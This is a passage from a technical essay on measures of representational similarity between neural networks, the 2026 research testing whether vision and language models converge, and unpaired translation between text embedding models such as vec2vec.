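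Duplicating a neuron affects CKA in the same way as scaling it. If a network stores c in nine identical neurons, CKA treats c as though one neuron stored it at three times the strength. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical paper on when networks that solve the same task must align, proves that exact alignment, as it defines the term, doesn't guarantee a high CKA, because scaling, duplication and redundant features all change the score. The paper also defines a corrected CKA that removes these effects first, and exact alignment guarantees a perfect score on that version.

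*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) explains why CKA favours high-variance directions. Suppose we assign each input a random target number and fit a linear readout from each of two networks to those targets, with a penalty on large weights. The average agreement between the two readouts, suitably normalised, equals linear CKA. A readout can pick up a high-variance direction with small weights, so these directions dominate the average. CCA corresponds to penalising the size of the readout's output instead, so a direction's variance doesn't affect the score.

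This also suggests a better test for a researcher interested in a particular latent, which is to compare the networks' readouts of that latent. If the target is c, the readouts from the two toy networks are perfectly correlated for any nonzero p. The networks look different only when the score is averaged over random targets.

### Variance in trained networks

Trained networks can have imbalances as large as the toy example's. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to output two binary features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. Both outputs were yes-or-no classifications from the last hidden layer, but the easy feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one only about 5%. CKA weights directions by the square of their variance, so if each feature occupied one direction, the easy one would count about a hundred times as much.

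An earlier paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), shows how this can distort a comparison. The experiment used RSA to compare many small networks, each trained to output two features of varying difficulty. One of the hard features was whether a sum was odd or even. Two networks that both computed this feature over two sets of inputs scored as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple linear features. Using the scores to identify which networks computed the same features would therefore have given the wrong answer.

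Architecture can have a similar effect. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that both CKA and a variant of CCA grouped recurrent networks by architecture, even when all had learned the same task. Harvey and colleagues cite it as a case where networks performed a task with similar dynamical algorithms but different geometry.

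A variable that accounts for most of a layer's variance is probably important to what the network does, and Kornblith and colleagues had good reasons for wanting a score that is sensitive to it. But a low score does not prove that a variable with less variance is missing.

### Scores and conditional entropy

Two latents are the same up to relabelling when each has zero conditional entropy given the other. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) use a similar definition in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They count two representations, A and B, as similar when neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. If each network's activations depend only on the input, this is equivalent to H(A | B) = H(B | A) = 0. They also define a weaker relation, functional similarity for a task, which requires only that neither representation contains information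 about the task's answer that the other lacks.

The toy networks are functionally similar for the task of reporting c, but not in the stronger sense, because each has one bit that can't be recovered from the other. Both statements hold for any nonzero p and q, so conditional entropy leads to the same conclusion even as CKA varies from 0.01 to 0.99.

Researchers can't measure similarity by naively computing the conditional entropy of network B's vectors given network A's, because in a sample it is zero for nearly any two networks. Given 1,000 photographs, a network will almost always produce a slightly different vector for each one. A lookup table with 1,000 entries can then translate A's vectors into B's without error, even if B's vectors are random numbers. A useful test has to limit which kinds of translation count and check the translation on new inputs.

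Almudévar and Ortega measure usable information, which is the information that a predictor from some chosen family can extract. If the predictors are linear, for example, a variable that is hard to decode linearly counts for little. They find that CKA, RSA and Procrustes estimate usable information under particular restrictions. Two representations may therefore differ under a restricted family of predictors but be identical under a more flexible one. Kornblith and colleagues warn that the dependence measure behind CKA does not estimate mutual information. The two claims are compatible because mutual information places no limit on the predictor.

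A score can even be zero when one network fully determines the other's latent. Suppose network A stores c and network B stores (c·a, a), the exclusive-or encoding that a linear probe cannot decode. B's two values together determine c, but over balanced inputs c is uncorrelated with each of them. Linear CKA, CCA and linear predictivity are therefore all zero, and rescaling the neurons does not change this.

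High scores can also be misleading. If two networks each pass on every pixel of a picture of television static unchanged, all six scores show a perfect match. Yet the two halves of the picture share no information, so the only natural latent over them is a constant. The scores don't reflect this because they are computed only from the two sets of activations, which doesn't test whether separate observables determine a variable.

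Comparing a picture model with a caption model is a better test here. If one network receives only the picture and the other only the caption, anything they both encode must be recoverable from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition. The comparison still doesn't test mediation. A high score also doesn't mean that the networks encode little else. If each toy network has the shared bit at strength 3 and ten private bits, which the other network lacks, at strength ½, then with enough inputs CKA is still 81/81.625, or about 0.99.

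### Disagreement and manipulation

If the scores were imperfect measurements of one underlying quantity, they should at least agree on which networks are alike. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) checked this in *ReSi*, a benchmark that runs six tests on 24 similarity measures, using language, image and graph networks. Two tests check whether networks with lower similarity differ more in accuracy or individual outputs. Three check whether a measure can distinguish groups of networks that should differ, for instance because some were trained on random labels. The last checks whether layers far apart in a network score as less similar than neighbouring layers.

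No measure did best in all three domains. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while the best measure for vision was a rarely used one related to mKNN. Data preparation also affected the results. Two versions of Procrustes distance differed only in whether they first scaled the matrices to the same size. On one graph network, similarity scores from the scaled version correlated at 0.63 with agreement in the networks' outputs, while scores from the unscaled version correlated at −0.18.

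The tests also have weaknesses. Except when comparing layers, they use only the last hidden layer. The researchers also can't fully control what a network learns, so two networks from the same group may differ internally. But this is unlikely to explain why the same measure does so well in one domain and so much worse in another.

Other comparisons also show that similarity scores can differ. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) introduced the idea of judging scores by whether they track differences in function, and found that a weighted version of CCA did worse than CKA and Procrustes on language tasks. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) attributes conflicts between scores to differences in which transformations they ignore. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*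 (2025) found that CKA could disagree considerably with model stitching, which connects the front of one network to the back of another and tests whether the combination works.

The choice of score also affects the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues reported that models' representations become more similar as the models become more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that this trend was clear for neighbour overlap, an ordinal score that depends on the order of distances, but very weak for CKA, a cardinal score that depends on their size.

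A researcher can also raise or lower a score deliberately. With many inputs, moving one input's vector far enough from the rest in one network can bring CKA close to zero, because that vector's dot product with itself then swamps everything else in that network's table while the other network's table is unchanged. If the vector moves in a direction that later layers ignore, the network's outputs don't change. If the same input is instead an extreme outlier in both networks, CKA approaches 1 however differently they arrange the other inputs.

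*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) takes a more systematic approach, adjusting synthetic data step by step to maximise its similarity to brain recordings. The synthetic data could reach high scores without encoding the task-relevant information in the way the recordings did, especially with CKA. The optimisation captured the recordings' highest-variance direction first, and it captured lower-variance directions much earlier with Procrustes than with CKA. The threshold for a good score varied with both the measure and the dataset. A reported similarity of 0.8 between two systems therefore means little unless readers know which measure and inputs the researchers used and what alternatives they compared the score with.

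### What a matching structure is about

Even a perfect score on every similarity measure would not establish what the matching representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026) raise this objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The puzzle concerns the naive view that a brain state represents dogs because dogs cause it. A horse in poor light may cause the same state. The state could represent dogs, in which case the brain has made a mistake, or it could represent "dogs, or horses in poor light", in which case it hasn't. The causes are the same on both readings, so they don't determine which is correct. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The naive view also doesn't determine which link in the causal chain the state represents, since a dog produces the state only by way of reflected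 light and an image on the retina.

Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores face the same problem, because they are computed entirely from how activations vary with inputs. If two networks both respond to a horse in dim light as they would to a dog, their similarity score rises. The score doesn't show whether they share the concept of a dog and make the same mistake, or share a different concept and apply it correctly.

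Geometry alone doesn't determine even the subject matter of a representation. If one network places the twelve months evenly around a circle and another does the same with twelve hues, an experimenter could pair January with red and continue in order around both circles. All six scores would then be perfect, though one network represents months and the other hues. In a real experiment the shared inputs determine the pairing, which rules out such an extreme case. But then the link to the subject matter comes from the experimenter's choice of inputs, not from the matching geometry.

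Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie a state's content to its function. On these theories, a state represents dogs if the system uses it to deal with dogs and succeeds because it does so. Some versions require a history of evolution, which networks lack, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea lets learning fill the same role. To apply his account to a network, researchers would have to find out which later components use a representation and for what. This requires experiments on the network's internal workings, and more similarity scores can't replace them.

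The objection is strongest against the claim that networks are converging on reality itself. Landau and Keren accept that the hypothesis can also be read more modestly, as the claim that networks converge on a shared statistical model of their data. The natural latents theorem requires nothing stronger. If two networks' latents determine each other over all the inputs, the theorem's conclusion holds whatever we call the latent.

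It is harder to defend the step from a shared latent to a human concept. An AI's variable and a person's concept of a dog could agree on every well-lit photograph and differ only on dark ones, and someone who wants the AI to look after dogs would need to know about that difference. Testing on photographs of dimly lit horses would help to distinguish "dog" from "dog-like shape". It wouldn't distinguish "dog" from "what people would label a dog" unless the test also included pictures that people label wrongly.

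## Do vision and language models become more alike as they grow?

Huh and colleagues tested their hypothesis by comparing vision models, most of which had learned only from pictures, with language models that had learned only from text. They gave the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave the language models the captions. For each picture, they measured how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model had captions that were also among the ten nearest to its own caption in the language model (neighbour overlap with k = 10). Nobody knows in advance which layers of two such models correspond, so they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

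The better a language model predicted ordinary web text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger vision models also matched the language models more closely. CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures with their captions, matched them better than the other vision models did, but the match weakened after further training to classify images. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did.

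The scores are low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), a critical re-examination, reports an overlap of 0.135 between DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or text, and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B. On average, the two models agree on 1.35 of the ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that two vision models, or two language models, reach about 0.5 on Wikipedia pairs. The best layers of the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B, both much newer than the first pair, reached only 0.143.

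The representations of vision and language models are far more similar than chance would predict, but far less similar than those of two models of the same kind. Several papers published in 2026 examine whether this similarity really increases as models grow, and what the representations have in common.

### Similarity by chance

Two unrelated representations rarely get a similarity score of exactly zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that, for some measures, the score expected by chance rises with network size, so larger models can look more alike even when their representations are unrelated.

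Random numbers show how this happens. Suppose we fill two matrices with independent noise, each with n rows for the inputs and d columns for the neurons, and compute linear CKA. In both of its n × n tables of dot products, the diagonal entries are all close to d. The other entries are only about √d in size and have random signs, so they cancel when we compare the tables, while the diagonals match. The diagonal accounts for a share d/(n + d) of each table's sum of squares, which gives

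chance CKA ≈ d/(n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, two networks of pure noise score about 0.5 if each has 1,024 neurons and about 0.8 if each has 4,096. Real networks have a lower chance level because they concentrate their variance in fewer directions than noise does, but it still tends to grow with width. When networks are narrow relative to the number of inputs, the chance level is roughly proportional to d/n, the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. In the models that Gröger and colleagues compared, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

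Neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width in this way. If two models' neighbours are unrelated, each of the first model's k neighbours has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among the second model's, however many neurons either model has. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01.

Keeping only the highest-scoring pair of layers inflates both kinds of score. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be above their average. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over M pairs is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where μ is the average chance score, σ measures how much chance scores vary, and C is a constant. Deeper models have more pairs, so the search inflates their scores more.

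Their correction estimates the chance level by breaking the link between pictures and captions:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random caption, apply the same shuffle to every layer, and find the maximum again. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Sort the 200 shuffled maxima together with s, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold τ.
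4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A perfect score remains 1, and a score that random pairing could easily produce becomes 0. For example, a raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and a raw overlap of 0.135 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.117. Each shuffle has to repeat the search for the best layers, because correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores in a test on pure noise.

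Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. For Procrustes distance, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only very close pairs of inputs showed no alignment after correction, which suggests that the models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. A comparison of video models with language models gave the same pattern.

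The original argument for convergence relied on neighbour overlap from the start because, as Bangachev and colleagues noted, the CKA trend was very weak. Losing that trend therefore weakens the argument only somewhat. A weak trend can still have a correlation of 0.86, since correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how much. The neighbour overlap that survives shuffling is limited evidence for convergence, because shuffling tests only whether the two models share anything at all. Models that agreed only on broad subject matter would pass easily.

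### Larger collections of pictures

A thousand pictures is a small sample of Wikipedia. If only two of them show cars, the second car will probably be the first car's nearest neighbour in both a vision model and a language model, because nothing else in the sample is as similar. In a collection of a million, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it may be a caption that names the same make, so the two models no longer match even though both neighbours are reasonable.

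Koepke and colleagues tested this by searching for the neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger, deduplicated collections. With k = 10 neighbours, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The overlap fell much less for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, so larger collections don't make agreement impossible.

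When k was instead set to 1% of the items, almost exactly the proportion in the original experiment, overlap stayed stable at every collection size. Among a million Wikipedia items, the trend with language-model performance disappeared at k = 10 and returned at k = 10,000. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original experiment measured agreement about broad categories. On their view, the "local" neighbourhoods of the Aristotelian hypothesis are also coarse, since ten items out of 1,024 are about the same share as 10,000 out of a million.

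One objection is that a score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance, compared with 14 times chance in the original experiment, because chance overlap among 15 million items is less than one in a million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so a score far above chance but close to zero indicates partial agreement, not convergence. Their reply seems right against the claim that the representations are becoming the same, but the comparison with chance is still good evidence that the two models share some information.

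Suppose two networks sort items into the same groups but order the items within each group in unrelated ways. If each group has g items, the expected overlap is k/(g − 1). An overlap of 0.135 at k = 10 then corresponds to groups of 75, or about 14 groups among 1,024 items. If the networks shared only these 14 groups, each group would contain about a million items in the set of 15 million, and the overlap would be around 0.00001. The measured overlap is 0.008, which corresponds to groups of about 1,250. The networks therefore appear to share finer distinctions than the original score suggests, although Koepke and colleagues caution that most of the surviving matches they inspected were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

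To find out what the models share, Koepke and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and had another model write captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length until captions reached 100 to 250 words. CKA then reached 83–92% of the level between two vision models, while RSA, which depends on the full ordering of distances, reached only 51–58%. Three directions of variation accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. With only those three, RSA between a vision model and a language model was 0.75, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. The remaining directions weren't noise, because adding them kept raising each model's agreement with its own full representation.

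One of their results suggests that vision and language models share more than categories. Within a single class, RSA between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the vision models' level, a larger fraction than for the full ordering. With a detailed enough caption, the models also seem to agree on a good deal about how one photograph of a dog differs from another.

Other work supports the broader claim. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports much stronger alignment between the centres of clusters than within clusters, across several datasets and measures. For most measures, the first ten dimensions of variation captured most of the alignment, but neighbour overlap needed about 100. Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions were enough for neighbour overlap in language models with 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions.

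The original design also relies on each picture having exactly one caption, but a picture can be described in many ways and a description can fit many pictures. When Koepke and colleagues added as many as a dozen generated pictures per caption, or captions per picture, neighbour overlap fell. The drop is partly due to a flaw in the score, because an extra picture for the same caption can displace other neighbours in one model and not in the other. The researchers don't count the drop as evidence that the representations themselves disagree.

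### Newer language models and better captions

Huh and colleagues expected language models to become more aligned with vision models as they improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, including many released since the original experiment. They fitted a line to the original models' scores and checked how well it predicted the scores of newer ones.

The line predicted the newer models' alignment with DINOv2 badly when performance was measured by four tests of knowledge and reasoning. R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58, and a negative value means that guessing the newer models' average would have been more accurate. Their alignment appeared to have levelled off, and leaving out models with extra training to follow instructions or to reason didn't change this. The line did somewhat better, with R² between 0.30 and 0.49, when the researchers measured performance by text prediction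 or by HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. But these measures no longer distinguish well between the newest models, which score close to the maximum on them.

Herbst and colleagues suspected that the problem was the Wikipedia captions, which are often short and may say little about what the picture shows. They compared 21 generative language models with DINOv3. With Wikipedia captions, the correlation between neighbour overlap and scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 0.46. With DOCCI, a set of photographs that people had described in detail, it was 0.66. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone didn't explain the difference. The highest overlap on DOCCI was also above 0.3, more than twice the Wikipedia figure.

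The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different things. Koepke and colleagues tested whether newer models continue the trend seen in older ones on Wikipedia captions, while Herbst and colleagues tested whether better models score higher within a mixed set of old and new models. A curve that rises and then flattens would pass the second test but fail the first. The choice of captions clearly matters too, but Herbst and colleagues used k = 10 and 1,024 items throughout, so their results concern agreement at the same coarse scale as the original experiment.

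The trend also depends on which capability is measured. On DOCCI, overlap correlated at 0.73 with scores on a science question test but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. A language model can become much better at arithmetic without learning anything new about what pictures show. For audio, Koepke and colleagues found almost no trend with language-model performance, possibly because the captions of their sound clips were so brief.

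### Links and distances

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are in each small neighbourhood, while CKA uses the size of every similarity across the whole collection. When only one of them keeps its trend after correction, either difference could be responsible. You et al. separated the two by adding a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances.

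You et al. used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the items, directly or through other items. For 1,024 items, it has 1,023 links. They built one tree from the vision model's distances and another from the language model's, then measured the share of links that appear in both. After correction for chance, tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the same 204 pairs of models. They concluded that convergence isn't merely local.

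They then made both measures sensitive to distance. A link that appears in both models no longer counted as 1 but as

w = exp(−|log D − log D′| / τ),

where D and D′ are its lengths in the two models, after scaling each model's distances to a common size. A small τ penalises even slight differences in length. (This τ has nothing to do with the threshold in the correction for chance.) The table shows the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10%, and how much of each measure remained on average.

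| τ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The striking result in the last row is unsurprising, because at τ = 0.01 a difference of only 1% in length cuts a link's weight to 0.37, so few links between such different models could survive. The first two rows suggest that the lengths of shared links typically differ by something like 10–15%. Whether that is a lot depends on how much distances vary within each model. The trend with model size is more informative. It weakened as the requirement on distances became stricter, which means that larger models agree more about which items belong together, but it is much less clear that they agree more about how far apart those items are.

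A newer result suggests closer agreement. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares how internal activity affects the outputs of vision and language models. For each word in a language model and each class in an image classifier, it uses the direction in the activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word or class. The directions from vision and language models matched approximately up to a rotation. Since a rotation leaves all distances unchanged, this is a stronger match than neighbour overlap can show. But each direction represents a whole word or class, and the other studies also find the most agreement at the level of categories.

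### Do the studies conflict?

By late 2026, different groups had described the shared structure as a complete representation, as local neighbourhoods, as coarse categories and as a pattern of links. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these conclusions conflict mainly because the groups applied tests of different strength. Two models might agree on any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

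1. the k nearest neighbours of each item;
2. the order in which all other items lie from each item;
3. the order of all distances between all pairs of items;
4. the distances themselves, up to a common scale.

Exact agreement at any level guarantees agreement at the levels above it in the list, but not below. The spanning tree follows from level 3 but not from level 1 or 2. It also doesn't determine an item's k neighbours, so it lies on a separate branch. Shi and colleagues call the arrangement a lattice because any two tests have a weakest test that implies both and a strongest test that both imply. The Platonic hypothesis implies agreement on distances, at the strong end of the lattice, but its main evidence comes from neighbour overlap, near the weak end.

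The lattice by itself only sorts the claims. Shi and colleagues also reanalysed three of the findings.

They explain the fall in neighbour overlap by counting the items that cross a boundary. If a picture has k = 10 nearest neighbours in the vision model, then for a given cut-off distance in the language model, some of the ten will lie beyond the cut-off and some other items will lie inside it. The number of neighbours that the language model replaces always lies between these two counts. When the cut-off makes both expected counts equal to the same value κ, the expected number of replaced neighbours is within √(κ/2) of κ, provided that the items are independent samples. Overlap is therefore roughly 1 − κ/k.

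In a larger collection, a picture's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so small disagreements about distance change more of the items that count as neighbours. Shi and colleagues measured this on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. With k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew. Each doubling removed about a third of the overlap, compared with about an eighth for pairs of vision models and less than a hundredth for language models that differed only in their random starting point. When k = 10 and k = 100 were the same share of their respective collections, their scores differed by at most 4%.

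They conclude that the collapse Koepke and colleagues reported is at least partly a change of scale. This usefully clarifies the result but hardly rebuts it, since Koepke and colleagues also say that a larger collection tests finer distinctions. Both groups agree that vision and language models share few close neighbours. The slower decline in the other pairs shows that such low overlap isn't inevitable.

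The shortest link from any item must belong to the minimum spanning tree, because if the tree connected the item only through longer links, swapping one of them for the shortest would reduce the total length. A tree therefore contains every item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. In the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, they made up 84–85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap is thus mostly neighbour overlap with k = 1, which explains why You and colleagues found the two measures so closely correlated. The remaining links, which connect separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this part of the overlap grows with model size. The evidence for convergence in global structure is therefore weaker than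 it appeared.

Correcting for chance can erase a rise in CKA with model size. The CKA expected by chance differs between layers because it depends on how many directions the activations effectively spread over. When researchers keep the best pair of layers and then correct for chance, the layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold, even if the best real score came from other layers. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.50 and 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the larger model looks less aligned.

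Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real model families. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1, from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA. In Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold, the correlation barely changed. When they fixed the layer in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that convergence in global structure remains an open question.

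This is a fair conclusion, though the evidence is thin. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but the correction reversed it too. A more worrying result came when they left out a step Huh and colleagues use, clipping extreme activation values before comparing models. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. This was one family at one depth, but it means that even the sturdier trend can depend on how researchers prepare the data.

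Shi and colleagues also ruled out one defense of the stronger hypothesis, that CKA is low only because the models differ in scale. Two models could put all distances in the same order, but CKA would still be low if one of them consistently stretched the long ones. To test this, the researchers fitted curves that could bend distances in any order-preserving way. The curves explained a median of about 0.1% or less of the difference that a straight line left unexplained. Vision and language models therefore differ in which items they place further apart, as well as in how much further.

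### What the overlap implies for latents

None of these studies tested for natural latents, so reading their results in those terms is an interpretation. The vision models received only the pictures and the language models only the captions, so whatever their representations have in common comes close to meeting the redundancy condition.

Neighbour overlap only approximately measures redundancy, because redundancy concerns a particular variable, such as whether the picture shows a church, while overlap averages over whatever the models encode. Overlap can be low even when the models agree perfectly on that variable, since each may also encode many details that change the order of its neighbours.

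Mainly coarse categories pass the approximate test, along with some detail when the caption is rich enough to supply it. This matters because, by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, if "church" can be read reliably from both pictures and captions, any latent that accounts for everything pictures and captions have in common must contain it. Two minds that each had such a latent would both have the category, however different they were otherwise.

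Redundancy alone doesn't pick out one latent, though, because "building", "church" and "church or castle" could all pass a redundancy test. The rising trend may also only mean that better language models extract more of the information a caption contains about the picture. That would make the same categories easier to recover from the text without bringing the two models any closer to a complete shared description of the world.

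None of these experiments tests mediation, the condition that would show whether the shared variable is complete. Coarse categories would almost certainly fail such a test, because the picture still helps to predict the caption once the category is known. Among photographs of dogs, for example, one that shows a beach is more likely to have a caption that mentions sand. Koepke and colleagues also found agreement within single ImageNet classes, which would be hard to explain if pictures of dogs and their captions had only the category "dog" in common.

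## Translating between networks and matching single features

A similarity score summarises how alike two sets of vectors are. Translation is harder, because it means taking one network's vector for an input and producing the other network's vector for that input. If translation succeeds on new inputs, the second representation is approximately a function of the first, which is the relation in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. If it works perfectly in both directions, the two representations are the same up to relabelling.

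A perfect translator always exists between two networks that each keep their whole input, so successful translation doesn't show that a natural latent exists. It also matters whether the networks discard the same information, which few experiments test directly.

### Text embeddings without paired examples

The easiest way to build a translator between two networks is to run the same inputs through both and fit a map to the pairs of vectors. A stricter test is to fit the map using vectors from each network without knowing which ones belong together. Researchers first did this with single words. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) recounts that a rotation relates word vectors learned separately from different languages, and that researchers could find the rotation without any translated pairs.

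Translating between networks without paired examples is like matching the same three towns on two unlabelled maps, one of which is rotated. The towns can be matched if the distances between them are 3, 4 and 5 kilometres, but not if all three distances are 4 kilometres. Similarly, if two networks each apply a different rotation to Gaussian noise, there is no way to learn the correct translation without pairs, because the noise looks the same from every direction. Successful translation without pairs therefore shows that the data have an irregular structure and that both networks preserve it.

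Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended the idea to whole passages of text. An embedding model turns a passage into a single vector, its embedding. Jha and colleagues gave two such models a million passages each from Natural Questions, a set of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. The two sets had no passages in common. Their system, vec2vec, translates a vector x from model 1 to model 2 in three steps:

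1. An input adapter A₁, which is a small network, moves x into a shared space.
2. A network T, which serves both models, processes the result there.
3. An output adapter B₂ moves the result into model 2's space.

The translation is F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))), and F₂ translates the other way with A₂ and B₁. All these parts learn together from four kinds of error:

- Adversarial loss: other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and vec2vec learns to fool them. A second set of discriminators does the same in the shared space, where it tries to tell which model a vector came from.
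- Reconstruction loss: a vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- Cycle loss: a vector translated to the other model and back should also return unchanged, so training reduces the average of ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².
- Similarity loss: two passages should be as similar after translation as before.

The cycle loss alone can't ensure a correct translation. A translator that swapped cats with dogs in both directions would return every vector to its starting point. It might also fool the discriminators, if passages about cats and dogs were equally common. The similarity loss helps because cats and dogs have different relations to everything else. For one pair of models, removing any one of the cycle loss, the similarity loss or the discriminators in the shared space reduced accuracy from 0.91 to zero.

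To measure accuracy, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's vector and checked whether the closest of the target model's vectors belonged to the same passage. The table shows the range of accuracies across pairs of models. Models with the same backbone build on the same language model.

| Test | Candidates | Accuracy with vec2vec | Accuracy without translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, same backbone | 8,192 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
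| Natural Questions, different backbones | 8,192 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tweets, different backbones | 800 | 0.53–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Medical records, different backbones | 8,192 | 0.01–0.60 | 0.00 |
| To or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0.00–0.72 | not applicable |
| To or from Qwen, a much larger model | 1,024 | 0.88–0.92 | not applicable |

The first row adds little evidence because three of the five main models build on the language model BERT, and their vectors are so alike that they need no translation. Translations among these three make up six of the twenty translation directions tested. The results for the other fourteen are impressive, since a random guess would be right once in 8,192 attempts.

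The translator, trained only on Natural Questions, lost detail on the medical records, which contain a lot of specialist vocabulary. The average cosine similarity between translated and true vectors hardly fell, but the translator often couldn't identify the right record. Cosine similarity is a poor guide here, because a simpler baseline reached 0.93 on one pair of models while getting almost every match wrong.

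The CLIP results are among the weakest, but they are the most relevant to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because CLIP learned from pictures as well as text. Jha and colleagues limit their own conjecture to networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data.

Some of the failures come from the method. Accuracy was 0.01 with 10,000 vectors from one of the models and 0.81 with 50,000. Adversarial training is also unstable. With a fixed training budget, 14 of 15 random starts reached 80% accuracy for models with the same backbone, but only 3 of 15 did for models with different backbones. The accuracies in the table come from the best of several starts.

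### How much a correct match reveals

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) repeated the main experiment with a much simpler method. It sorts each model's vectors into 20 clusters, then pairs clusters across the models so that the similarities between clusters in one model match those between their counterparts in the other. After repeating this 30 times, it describes each vector by its similarity to the cluster centres and uses these descriptions to find rough matches between the models' vectors. Finally, it fits a rotation to these matches and refines that rotation.

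Accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 for every pair of the five main models, including those on which vec2vec had scored 0.82 and 0.84. One pair still had occasional runs with about 90% accuracy. We can therefore infer little about the embeddings from vec2vec's instability, and a map close to a rotation is enough to match passages from the same source. A run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU.

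The mean cosine between Dar's translated vectors and the true ones was only 0.49 to 0.71, after subtracting each model's average vector. The squared cosine is the fraction of the true vector's squared length that the translated vector accounts for, so the map captured roughly a quarter to a half of the target. A perfect rotation would be strong evidence, since it loses nothing and works in both directions.

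Matching can still be almost perfect because the wrong candidates are usually much further away. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a magnitude of about 0.04, and the best of 8,192 random candidates would reach only about 0.13. Real passages are more similar to one another than random directions are, but a cosine of 0.5 is often enough to identify the right passage.

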